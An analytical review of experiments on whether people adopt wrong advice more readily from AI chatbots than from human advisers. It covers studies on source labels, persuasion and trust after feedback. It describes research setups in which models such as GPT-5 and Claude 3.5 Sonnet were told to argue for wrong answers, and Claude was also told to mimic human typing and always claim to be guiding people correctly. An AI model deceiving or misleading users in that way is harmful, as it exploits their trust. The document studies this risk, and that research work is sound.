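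The name did affect how quickly people responded. In the first experiment, they took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's verdicts. Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer, and concluded that people demand slightly more evidence when the advice comes from an AI. They call this algorithm aversion. It's very mild, since the extra caution didn't lead people to reject more of the AI's advice.

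### Rating the adviser and following the advice

Radiologists in the chest X-ray study rated advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was attributed to CHEST-AI than when the same advice was attributed to Dr. Johnson. The gap was smaller among the other doctors and could be due to chance. Despite giving the AI lower ratings, radiologists accepted its diagnoses, including the wrong ones, about as often as the human's.

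Gaube and colleagues suggest that the gap in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, that the ratings may not have reflected the doctors' real attitudes, or that doctors may have given the answers they thought looked best.

The rating questions suggest another explanation. Two of the four were about the findings in the case, and two were about whether the doctor trusted the source and would consult it again. A radiologist may have little faith in image-reading software in general but still agree with its diagnosis after seeing what could be a collapsed lung on the X-ray. Accepting a diagnosis is also a yes-or-no choice, so a half-point drop in the rating changes only the decisions that were already close. A doctor who accepts anything she would rate above 4, for example, accepts a diagnosis whether she would rate it 5 or 5.5.

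People can also rate a chatbot above a human adviser without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a donation with either a language model or another person, each giving their own advice. Those who talked to the model rated their adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but they donated about as much as those who were advised by a person or got no advice. Since neither adviser shifted donations, the study reveals little about whether greater trust in the model would lead people to follow it more. A survey in which people say they trust chatbots more than doctors, or less, is therefore weak evidence of whose wrong advice they would follow.

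### Exam answers from "an AI chatbot" and "an expert"

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) compared the two labels using advice from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In April 2023, 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, most of them studying business, answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. Zhang told 56 students that the advice came from an "AI chatbot" and 62 that it came from an "expert", with no name or field given. Of the 118 students, 66 also received a written justification with each answer. One student said by email that they had pictured a different expert for each question, such as professors from various Berkeley departments.

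Zhang showed students the model's actual answers, with no planted errors. These were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the students' own answers before they saw the advice.

Students divided their confidence among the four options before and after the advice. Zhang measured the weight of advice as how far a student moved toward 100% confidence in the adviser's option, so a student who went from 20% to 60%, half of the way, has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about a third. Zhang calculates that students would have scored best with a weight of about 0.6, so they relied too little on the advice overall, counting both right and wrong advice.

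Zhang had predicted that students would give more weight to the chatbot. Among students who got answers without justifications, the difference was 2.7 percentage points in the chatbot's favour, well within what chance could produce. Adding justifications did not reliably change the effect of the label.

Students also gave right advice only 1.3 points more weight than wrong advice, a gap that could be chance too. The gap is small partly because the measure doesn't account for students' initial confidence in the advised answer, which affects how far they move. After Zhang adjusted for that confidence, right advice had about 5 points more weight than wrong advice, a statistically reliable difference.

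Students gave right advice more weight than wrong advice mostly when they read justifications. The difference was about 7 points for those students and about 2 points, which is within chance, for students who saw only an answer. Justifications did not significantly increase the weight students gave to advice overall. Zhang suggests that the model's reasoning was more coherent when its answer was right, which would have helped students tell good answers from bad ones without making them more willing to follow advice in general.

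None of Zhang's regressions tests whether the label mattered more for wrong answers than for right ones. The null result is for students' use of all the advice, 36% of which was wrong. Students may have been slightly more likely to follow wrong answers under the chatbot's name and slightly less likely to follow right ones, which would not show up in the pooled result.

The study is dated, since ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time and roughly one student in six had never used a chatbot. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises the wider evidence the same way, as showing that people's use of advice doesn't depend on whether the adviser is artificial or human.

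Later work suggests that labels can also matter in live conversation. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people debated a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that researchers presented either as an AI or as a human (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker). The chatbot ran on the same instructions under every label. Compared with a control group, people's confidence in the theory fell 13.8 points more under the human label and 7.9 points more under the AI label. The chatbot was arguing against false beliefs, and none of the human identities was a medical expert. But if the same thing happens with wrong advice, a chatbot would mislead more people when presented as a human than when presented as an AI.

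### A survival quiz that favoured the chatbot

The big gap in the other direction comes from an experiment in *Whom Do We Trust?* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023), which reports that people complied with a chatbot's advice 64% of the time and with a human's 31% of the time. These figures don't measure how often people followed wrong advice.

The 48 participants used a messaging app to answer 20 questions about wilderness survival, such as how to tell whether an unknown plant is safe to eat. Half the participants chatted with a supposed chatbot called COCCO, and half with Hugo, whose profile presented him as a researcher on the team, with no stated expertise in survival. In both conditions, an experimenter sent the messages and followed the same script.

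On half of the questions, the assistant was supposed to contradict the participant's answer, right or wrong, and offer a chance to change it. The researchers had prepared two hints for each question so that the assistant could always argue the other side. This advice was wrong when the participant had answered correctly and useful otherwise. People paired with COCCO changed 63.7% of 204 contradicted answers, and people paired with Hugo changed 31% of 200. These figures include both mistakes and corrections, which the researchers did not count separately.

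The gap was widest when the assistant objected without giving a reason. People changed half of their answers when COCCO did this, and 12.8% when Hugo did. When the assistant gave a hint with the objection, the rates were 72.6% for COCCO and 47% for Hugo. Perhaps people took an objection from COCCO to mean that the quiz software had marked them wrong, but thought Hugo might be a researcher checking how sure they were. Amiot and colleagues acknowledge that having the assistant both ask the questions and give the hints may have affected trust.

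COCCO and Hugo differed in more than their names. COCCO replied in about 2 seconds, while Hugo took about 12, showed a typing indicator and made occasional typos. COCCO also routinely announced that a hint was coming, which Hugo almost never did.

Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Those paired with COCCO could have assumed that the study was testing the chatbot and that they were supposed to go along with it. Amiot and colleagues reject this explanation because participants who followed COCCO more often also thought they had done worse on the quiz. They reject it too quickly, because someone who follows advice while believing it lowers their score looks like someone doing what they think the experimenter wants.

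The 33-point gap is probably not due to chance, even with only 24 people in each group. It is evidence that people yield more readily to a quiz chatbot than to a researcher who questions their answer. It can't show that they adopt more of a chatbot's errors, or that they would have resisted an actual survival expert.

### Whether to use advice, and how much

An average weight of advice reflects both whether people use the advice at all and how much they use it when they do. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, call the first step activation and the second integration. Across their experiments, they gave over 1,100 crowdworkers identical advice labelled as coming from an AI or from other people. The advice was actually the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, which the researchers sometimes shifted towards or away from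 the right answer. They told everyone that the source was 80% accurate.

Participants answered on a slider before and after seeing the advice. The researchers counted them as using the advice if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

| Task | Expected to do better | Used advice from people | Used advice from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising a US city | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
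| Spotting sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Guessing someone's income level | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |

The label shifted use of the advice by about 6 points each time, in favour of whichever source participants thought was better at the task. Among people who changed their answers, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference in how much weight they gave the two sources. Students in Zhang's study gave the advice no weight on 40% of the questions, which also suggests that people decide whether to use advice separately from how much weight to give it.

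If a name mainly affects the first step, it should increase the adoption of right and wrong answers alike. People would then adopt more of an AI's mistakes about paintings and fewer of its mistakes about sarcasm. This is only a prediction, because Vodrahalli and colleagues don't report results separately for wrong advice. The role of people's expectations is also less settled than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated the painting task and described the advice as 65% accurate, expectations made almost no difference to whether people used it. When they described it as 95% accurate, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

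The human advisers in those tasks were ordinary people. In a smaller experiment, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions, with advice from a real image-reading model that was labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. They used the advice 29.7% of the time when it was labeled as AI and 29.8% when it was labeled as human. The researchers point out that a doctor would normally know and trust the colleague she asks, whereas the supposed human adviser here was a stranger.

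### What a null result leaves open

"No significant difference" can mean that the name doesn't matter or that the experiment was too small to tell. The chest X-ray study has about 530 decisions on wrong advice. If they were split evenly between the two names, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 8 percentage points either way, or 12 within one specialty. Each doctor made two of these decisions, which probably widens the margin a little. The study is strong evidence against a gap as large as the 33 points in the survival quiz, at least among doctors reading X-rays. But it could easily have missed a gap of 5 points, which would matter in a hospital that reads thousands of X-rays.

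Zhang's result is less precise. For students who saw no justifications, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 points in the chatbot's favour to 9 points in the expert's. This only just excludes the 15-point effect that Logg and colleagues found with photographs. Zhang estimates that confirming a difference as small as the one observed would take 412 participants, about four times the sample. But by the standard formula, 412 is the number needed in each group, so the total is about seven times the sample.

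Researchers need even more data to show that a name leads people to follow wrong advice in particular, rather than advice in general. They must estimate the name's effect for wrong advice and for right advice, then subtract one from the other. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 times as wide as on either estimate alone, so matching the precision of a single estimate takes twice as much data.

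*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment in which people relied on a misleading article's false claims to a similar extent whether the article was attributed to an AI or a human. The Bayes factor was 2.48, meaning that the data were about two and a half times as likely if the source made no difference as if it made one. The researchers describe this as only anecdotal evidence of no difference, although the experiment had about 600 participants across six conditions.

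A label also can't influence people who don't notice it or don't believe it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the people who saw a text labelled as AI-written later said it gave no source. In the donation experiment, only 64% of the people advised by a human believed they were talking to one. To make sure students noticed the label, Zhang had them confirm who their adviser was and repeated it on every feedback page. In the chest X-ray study, the radiologists rated CHEST-AI lower, which shows that they had noticed the label.

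These experiments also make the two sources look equally competent. Gaube and colleagues described both as matching experts, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave both the same accuracy, and Zhang's students saw the right answer after every question. This makes the test of the name fair, but it also removes much of the reputation a name normally carries. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, a study of cybersecurity advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human, acknowledges that its labels leave out a source's past performance and discussion among colleagues. A patient may believe that a chatbot knows more than her doctor, or much less. An experiment that tells her they are equally good can't measure how many of the chatbot's errors she would adopt because of that belief.

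## How does a chatbot's wrong advice fare against advice from actual people?

Experiments that change only the stated source of advice leave out most of the differences between a chatbot and a person. A chatbot writes longer messages, produces them faster and can argue for almost any claim. To find out how much these differences matter, researchers have to give people advice from an actual chatbot or an actual person.

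Two groups of researchers have tested deliberately wrong advice from both chatbots and humans, and in both studies the chatbot persuaded people to give more wrong answers than the humans did. However, the human advisers were members of the public with no special knowledge of the questions. Other researchers have compared chatbots with doctors and champion debaters, but they didn't have the doctors or debaters give wrong answers on purpose.

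### GPT-5 against other participants

Jones and colleagues used the same basic procedure in all four of their experiments. People first answered 30 questions (24 in the fourth experiment), each with two options, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. About half of the questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. One asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. (It moves forward.)

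Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one question at a time. The researchers gave the adviser an answer to defend, right or wrong. The adviser defended the person's own answer in two of the first four conversations, and the answer the person had rejected in the other two and in the fifth. The person sent the first message, the two chatted for up to five minutes, and the person then answered the question again and gave a reason. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct and told people to think critically.

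The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers and included 386 adults in the United States after exclusions. Everyone answered the 24 questions, and then the software paired some of them and made one person in each pair the adviser. Like the model, human advisers were instructed to persuade the other person of the assigned answer. The people being advised learned the correct answer after each conversation.

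The fifth conversation gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers randomized whether the adviser was right. They also picked a question the person felt sure about, with an average confidence of 90%, so a wrong adviser had to talk someone out of a right answer they held firmly. There were 140 of these conversations with GPT-5 and 123 with a human.

| Adviser in the fifth conversation | Won agreement when right | Won agreement when wrong |
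|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% |

GPT-5 talked nearly two in three people out of a right answer, while the human advisers talked one in three out of theirs. These are shares of everyone who had the conversation, all of whom had disagreed with the adviser beforehand. Hardly any of the switching was due to chance, since the baseline switching rate for people this confident is about 5%.

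Assignment to advisers wasn't perfectly random. Of the 141 people assigned to GPT-5, 66 were placed there because no human partner had turned up within three minutes. People who join at quiet times may differ from others, but GPT-5's overall lead remained when the researchers excluded these 66. The size of the lead depended on the adviser's earlier record. In the fifth conversation, counting right and wrong answers together, GPT-5 was 39 points ahead of the humans when the adviser had been right all four times before, and 10 points ahead when it had been right twice.

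### A bigger lead on wrong answers?

GPT-5's lead over the humans was 13 points when the adviser was right and 30 points when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues tested whether the truth of the answer mattered more for human advisers than for GPT-5, and they found no reliable difference (p = .271). If truth mattered equally for both, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 27% of the time. The wider lead for wrong answers therefore does not establish that GPT-5 is especially good at defending falsehoods, or that people are especially bad at noticing a chatbot's errors.

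The leads of 30 and 13 points are hard to tell apart because each of the four percentages comes from only 60 or 70 people. By the standard formula, the 30-point lead on wrong answers has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, and the 13-point lead on right answers has a margin of about 15. The difference between the two leads is 17 points, with a margin of about 22, so the true difference could be 40 points or zero.

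The test also compared odds rather than percentage points. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so GPT-5's odds with a wrong answer were 63 to 37, or 1.7. GPT-5's odds were about 3.5 times the humans' when the answer was wrong and 1.9 times when it was right. Odds make the comparison fairer when one of the rates is already high, because an adviser who succeeds 65% of the time has less room to improve than one who succeeds 33% of the time.

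People adopted wrong answers from GPT-5 more often than wrong answers from another participant. The gap was 30 points, well outside the margin of error. It is still unclear whether the gap is larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

Discrimination (d′) is about 0.4 for GPT-5 and 0.8 for the human advisers, so people may have had more trouble telling GPT-5's right answers from its wrong ones. But people's greater willingness to follow GPT-5 accounts for about 23 points of the 30-point gap. If they had been as willing to follow the human advisers, with no change in discrimination, they would have adopted about 56% of the humans' wrong answers. In this experiment, willingness to follow reflects both how well the adviser argued and how trusting the listener was.

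GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers, but people who talked to it ended up with fewer right answers. Everyone began the fifth conversation with a 50% chance of having the right answer. The rates in the table imply that afterwards about 58% of answers were right among people who talked to GPT-5, compared with 66% among people who talked to a human. GPT-5 corrected more mistakes, but it also talked more people out of right answers, and half of its advice was wrong. If GPT-5 and a human were right equally often and persuaded people at these rates, GPT-5 would do more good only if both were right in more than about 70% of their disagreements with the people they advised. A chatbot that nobody has told to lie may well be right that often on questions like these, and it would probably be right more often than a stranger.

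### What the human advisers lacked

The human advisers' lack of special knowledge showed in their arguments, which Jones and colleagues had another language model sort by type. GPT-5 used calculations in 59% of its conversations and the humans in 13%. Even when they were defending a right answer, the humans said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One adviser claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". (The researchers had checked the sorting against human raters, but only on conversations with a chatbot.)

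A physics teacher would make fewer blunders like that and would presumably persuade people more often when right. It's harder to predict how persuasive she would be when wrong. An expert can argue better for a false claim, but she is also more likely to know it's false, and the experiment suggests that knowing this would make her less persuasive. The human advisers had answered the questions themselves beforehand, so the researchers could tell which of them were defending their own answers.

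| Human adviser in the fifth conversation | Won agreement when right | Won agreement when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defended their own first answer | 56% | 43% |
| Argued against their own first answer | 74% | 26% |

The human advisers were least persuasive when they had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves. They were much more persuasive when they believed the wrong answer. Each figure comes from roughly 30 people. The pattern is just short of statistical significance in the fifth conversation (p = .051), but it is significant across all the conversations in which the adviser and the person being advised disagreed.

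This matters for comparisons with experts because an expert who makes a mistake at work usually believes what she says, unlike one whom researchers have asked to give a wrong answer. GPT-5's lead shrinks from 30 points to 20 when it is compared with humans who believed their wrong answer. Part of its lead may come from people being worse at lying than the model is.

Some human advisers also gave up their assigned answer during the conversation, and others never argued for it. These lapses explain very little of the gap. The humans won agreement for 34% of wrong answers across the first and fifth conversations, and 37% if we exclude conversations in which the adviser gave up or didn't try. However, that comparison may be unfair to the humans, since an adviser might give up because the other person is impossible to persuade.

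Despite the neutral label, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, probably because its messages were about four times as long as the humans' and arrived just as quickly. GPT-5 may therefore have benefited from the reputation of AI as well as from its arguments.

The people with human advisers offer a small check on this. Of these people, 53% guessed that their adviser was an AI, about what chance would produce. In the fifth conversation, the human advisers persuaded similar shares of those who guessed AI and those who didn't (51% of one group and 47% of the other, a difference well within chance). The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and people reported them only after five conversations. Still, the result fits the experiments that change only the adviser's label, most of which found little effect, and it suggests that GPT-5's words influenced people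 more than its identity as an AI did.

### Human advisers with money at stake

Jones and colleagues paid participants by the hour and report no bonus for persuading anyone, so human advisers earned the same whether or not they made an effort. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was promoting. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, so the two sides had opposing interests whenever the persuader promoted a wrong one.

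In their main study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question. One group of 180 worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly decided whether this partner should steer the quiz taker towards the right or wrong answer. They told quiz takers that their partner could be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They instructed Claude to write casually, make occasional typos and always claim to be steering people towards the right answer.

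Quiz takers gave no answer before the chat, so the adoption rates below include people who would have chosen the persuader's answer anyway.

| Persuader | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | Quiz accuracy when persuader was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 62.4% |
| Nobody | – | – | 70.2% |

Wrong advice from human persuaders lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and wrong advice from Claude lowered it by 15.1 points, nearly twice as much. Claude's advice led people to miss about one in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right, compared with one in nine for the humans' advice.

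Both losses are much smaller than the roughly six in ten that people lost on Shaw and Nave's logic puzzles. The quiz takers had a warning and a financial reason to resist, and many of the questions were easy. Some had an absurd wrong option, such as "Lassie Armstrong" as the first person on the moon. When Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 easiest questions, people adopted wrong answers more often, at 50.2% for Claude and 40.5% for the humans, but the gap between the two hardly changed.

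A third kind of question was about future events, such as whether the Tesla share price would rise. Nobody knew the right answers yet, so an adviser who argued for the "wrong" one wasn't really misleading people on purpose. Without these forecasts, people adopted 40.0% of Claude's wrong answers and 28.2% of the humans', a difference of nearly 12 percentage points.

This study also addresses a question that the GPT-5 experiment left open, and suggests that the chatbot was more persuasive in general rather than especially hard to catch when wrong. Claude's lead over human persuaders was three times as large on wrong answers as on right ones in percentage points (10.3 against 3.5), but people followed right answers so often from either source that Claude had little room to do better on those. Its advantage in odds was similar for both. On the questions that weren't extremely easy, the odds that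 a person followed Claude were 1.64 times the odds for a human persuader when the answer was wrong, and 1.54 times when it was right. People were also about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones with either source (d′ was about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for the humans). Around 700 people answered ten questions each, which makes this better evidence than the GPT-5 experiment's 263 single conversations.

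Claude's lead was larger at the start than on average. Counting right and wrong answers together, its success rate began about 13 points above the humans' and fell by about one point with each question, while the humans' rate stayed flat.

In a second study, Liu and colleagues replaced Claude with the Chinese AI model DeepSeek v3 and compared its results with those of the human persuaders from the first study, on the types of question that both studies used. Quiz takers adopted 34.7% of DeepSeek's wrong answers and 28.2% of the humans'. For right answers, the rates were 91.9% and 89.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The quiz takers in the two studies joined at different times, so part of DeepSeek's 6.5-point lead on wrong answers could reflect differences in who signed up. Even if none of it does, the lead is about half of Claude's on the same types of question, which suggests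 that the size of a chatbot's advantage depends a good deal on the model.

### Longer messages or firmer claims?

Claude wrote about 70 words per conversation, while the paid humans wrote 14. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally", and the humans hedged more, with words such as "maybe" and "probably". Liu and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of Claude's lead each of these differences explained. When they considered all the differences together, only the words of certainty had a reliable effect, explaining about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead. The estimate for message length was larger but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

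That is weak evidence that chatbots are more persuasive because they sound sure. The estimate is correlational, and persuaders who write "absolutely" may differ from others in many ways that a word count doesn't measure. DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people.

Changing the messages themselves is a better test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), written partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than these experts did, even though the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised live for hours and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

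The experts also lost after training with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. They matched the AI only when the researchers also limited it to human typing speed and human-length messages. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can give in a short time. It's unclear whether the limits alone would have been enough.

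These experts specialized in persuasion rather than in the subject itself. A debating champion has no medical training, and patients don't usually choose doctors for their skill in argument. The experiments also measured persuasion, not whether people adopted planted errors. But they do rule out one explanation for the other results, that chatbots only beat humans who are unskilled or unmotivated.

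However, a chatbot's lead over people varies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some earlier studies found language models at least as persuasive as humans, while others found them less persuasive. It attributes much of that variation to the context of each study. The two experiments with planted errors used short text chats about quiz questions, where fast, detailed answers are a big advantage. A doctor who examines a patient in person can draw on things that a text chat leaves out.

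### Weak AI answers beside doctors' answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) comes closest of any study to testing a chatbot's bad advice against that of real experts. The researchers collected 150 medical questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply. They kept the doctors' replies and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four doctors then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers counted 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

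In three experiments with roughly 100 people each, every participant read ten questions, each with one answer. The answers came from a pool of 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Their average lengths were similar, at 40 to 47 words, so length gave the AI no advantage. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time.

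In the second experiment, people rated the answers without knowing where they came from. They imagined being the patient and said how likely they would be to follow the advice.

| Answer written by | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1 to 5) | Would follow (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on all three measures, but the differences could be due to chance. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people put too much trust in inaccurate medical advice from AI. The ratings do show that people did not mark weak answers down much.

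The ratings don't show that people are more forgiving of an AI's errors than of a doctor's, because the study had no separate group of wrong answers from doctors. The researchers sorted the AI's answers by accuracy but not the doctors'. If people had also rated 30 bad answers from doctors at 4.06 for trustworthiness, the study would have found a general inability to spot bad medical advice, rather than one specific to AI. Without that group, it's also impossible to compare how well people distinguish good answers from bad ones for each source.

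"Low accuracy" is also a looser category than "wrong". It could include answers that no doctor had rejected, because three "maybe" ratings and one "yes" from the four doctors were enough to put an answer there. The doctors may also have rated the AI harshly. Three of the four later scored the HealthTap replies, knowing which answers came from the AI, and as a group they rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the HealthTap replies. Six other doctors who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been no worse than the HealthTap doctors' replies.

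The third experiment comes closer to testing whether people accept bad advice more readily when they think an expert wrote it. Participants were told at the start that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had actually written them. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more trustworthy when they thought a doctor had written them. For the low-accuracy AI answers, the label made no detectable difference to trust (p = .49). But only about 33 people saw each label, and they were rating advice to somebody else rather than making decisions about their own health.

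### Who the humans were

The table sets out what each comparison can say about human advisers. Adoption rates are for wrong answers only.

| Study | Human comparator | What people knew about the source | Planted errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | Other participants with no special knowledge | Only "an advisor", though 94% recognised GPT-5 as an AI | From both GPT-5 and humans | 63% adopted from GPT-5, 33% from humans, among people who had disagreed |
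| Liu and colleagues, first study | Other participants, paid for persuading | Partner could be a human or an AI | From both Claude and humans | 45.7% adopted from Claude, 35.4% from humans, among all quiz takers |
| Liu and colleagues, second study | The human persuaders from the first study | Partner could be a human or an AI | From both DeepSeek and humans | 34.7% adopted from DeepSeek, 28.2% from humans, without random assignment between them |
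| Shekar and colleagues, second experiment | Doctors replying on a health website | Nothing | None; low-accuracy AI answers, but no selected wrong answers from doctors | 87% of low-accuracy AI answers judged valid, 81% of doctors' answers; within chance |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Canvassers, champion debaters and other skilled persuaders | – | None | AI more persuasive, except against coached experts when limited to human speed and length |

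## Do people notice the errors and trust the adviser less afterwards?

Most people who use a chatbot go back to it, so a wrong answer does less harm if it makes them more careful with the next one. In experiments, people became more careful when the researchers told them the right answers. When nobody did, they followed a chatbot that had been wrong every time about as often as one that had been right every time.

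A student who hears an adviser argue that the sourdough jar is half full on day 5 can reject that answer, decide that the adviser was wrong, and rely on it less next time. These reactions don't always occur together. She might stick to day 9 out of stubbornness and think no worse of the adviser, or accept day 5, learn the truth, rate the adviser as unreliable and still follow it again.

### A track record built over four conversations

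Jones and colleagues gave advisers a track record over four conversations and measured its effect in a fifth. In their first experiment, GPT-4.5 advised 123 students. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four conversations, in two or in none. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation covered a question they had felt unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. The adviser always argued against their answer and was right about half the time.

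Students accepted the fifth answer 95% of the time if the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had always been wrong. When an adviser with a perfect record then argued for a wrong answer, 23 of 24 students accepted it.

The 61% is harder to excuse, because if an adviser is always wrong on questions with two options, people can choose the other option. These students had just seen the adviser get all four questions wrong, and they still switched to its answer more often than the 40% expected by chance.

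The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never learned the correct answers. The adviser's record made no difference to their agreement rates, which were 90%, 88% and 89%. But rates this high leave little room for a good record to raise agreement, and the two experiments took place at different times.

The third experiment, with 420 students, dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly chose who would get feedback, and the fifth question for each student was one that student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

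| Final question | Feedback on earlier answers | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second experiment, student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third experiment, student sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third experiment, student sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Third experiment, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
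| Third experiment, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

The figures from the third experiment show how often people who started with the right answer adopted the adviser's planted error. Without feedback, 48% of students who talked to the adviser with the bad record adopted its wrong answer, compared with 38% of those whose adviser had a good record. That difference could easily be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 20 points, so a good record could still have increased adoption by up to 10 points.

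### Why the bad adviser was hard to spot

Students who got no feedback had little evidence for judging the adviser. They felt sure of their answers to all four early questions, but two of those answers were wrong. The adviser that was always right agreed with the two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while the adviser that was always wrong did the opposite. Both advisers therefore agreed with the students half the time, so students who didn't know which of their answers were right couldn't use agreement to tell the advisers apart.

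Jones and colleagues deliberately balanced agreement in this way because earlier research had found that people trust advisers who confidently agree with them. When people are usually right, this habit can help them pick out good advisers even without feedback. The balanced design removed that advantage, so the experiment may underestimate how well people judge a chatbot on subjects they know.

The question format also made bad advice harder to spot. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people guessed the dates of historical events and could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is clearly unreliable, but a wrong choice between two plausible options reveals much less. The two studies therefore can't show that people are better at judging human advisers than chatbots.

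### Feedback can also build too much trust

In the third experiment, feedback reduced adoption of a wrong answer from 48% to 21% when the adviser had always been wrong. When the adviser had got all four earlier answers right, feedback raised adoption from 38% to 67%, so more students gave up a right answer of their own for the adviser's wrong one.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The second experiment supports the claim that trust starts high, since students with no information about the adviser's accuracy followed it about 90% of the time. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, also found that people relied too much on poor AI advisers when they didn't know the advisers' quality, partly because of their expectations of AI. But the rise from 38% to 67% suggests that people who begin with doubts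 can also gain trust. Self-doubt may explain part of the rise, because students also learned from the feedback that they had been confidently wrong twice.

Shaw and Nave's participants adopted fewer wrong answers when they got both payment and feedback, but the chatbot in that study was often wrong. If a chatbot is nearly always right, feedback will mostly confirm that, and may leave people less prepared for its occasional errors.

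### One-line hints

About half of the students in the third experiment got hints, with no reasons given. Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether an adviser's track record works by building a relationship over several conversations, or whether people learn how reliable the adviser is, as they would with a barometer.

Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, and hints persuaded 17%. With feedback, a good record also raised adoption by 46 points in conversations and 19 points with hints. Hints started from a much lower rate, though, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the gains when they compared odds (p = .566). This fits the barometer explanation, but each group had only 39 to 61 people, and the change in students' confidence suggested that the record had a larger effect in conversations (p = .049).

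Even after students knew of four errors, arguments seem to have persuaded some of them. A wrong answer alone persuaded 6% of students, and a wrong answer with a conversation persuaded 21%. Neither rate was reliably above the chance baseline of about 3%, so it is uncertain whether adding a conversation made the wrong answer more persuasive.

The two formats also had different labels. Students who got hints knew the hints came from "an experimental AI assistant", while the others talked to "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made the hints less convincing, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of conversation.

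### When right answers win more often

Students in conversations were somewhat able to resist false arguments before they knew anything about the adviser's record. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, GPT-4.5 persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right, and 57% when it was wrong. By the final questions, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

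Confidence explains much of the change. Students felt sure about the early questions and least sure about the final ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations with language models from all four of their experiments. They estimated that the advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

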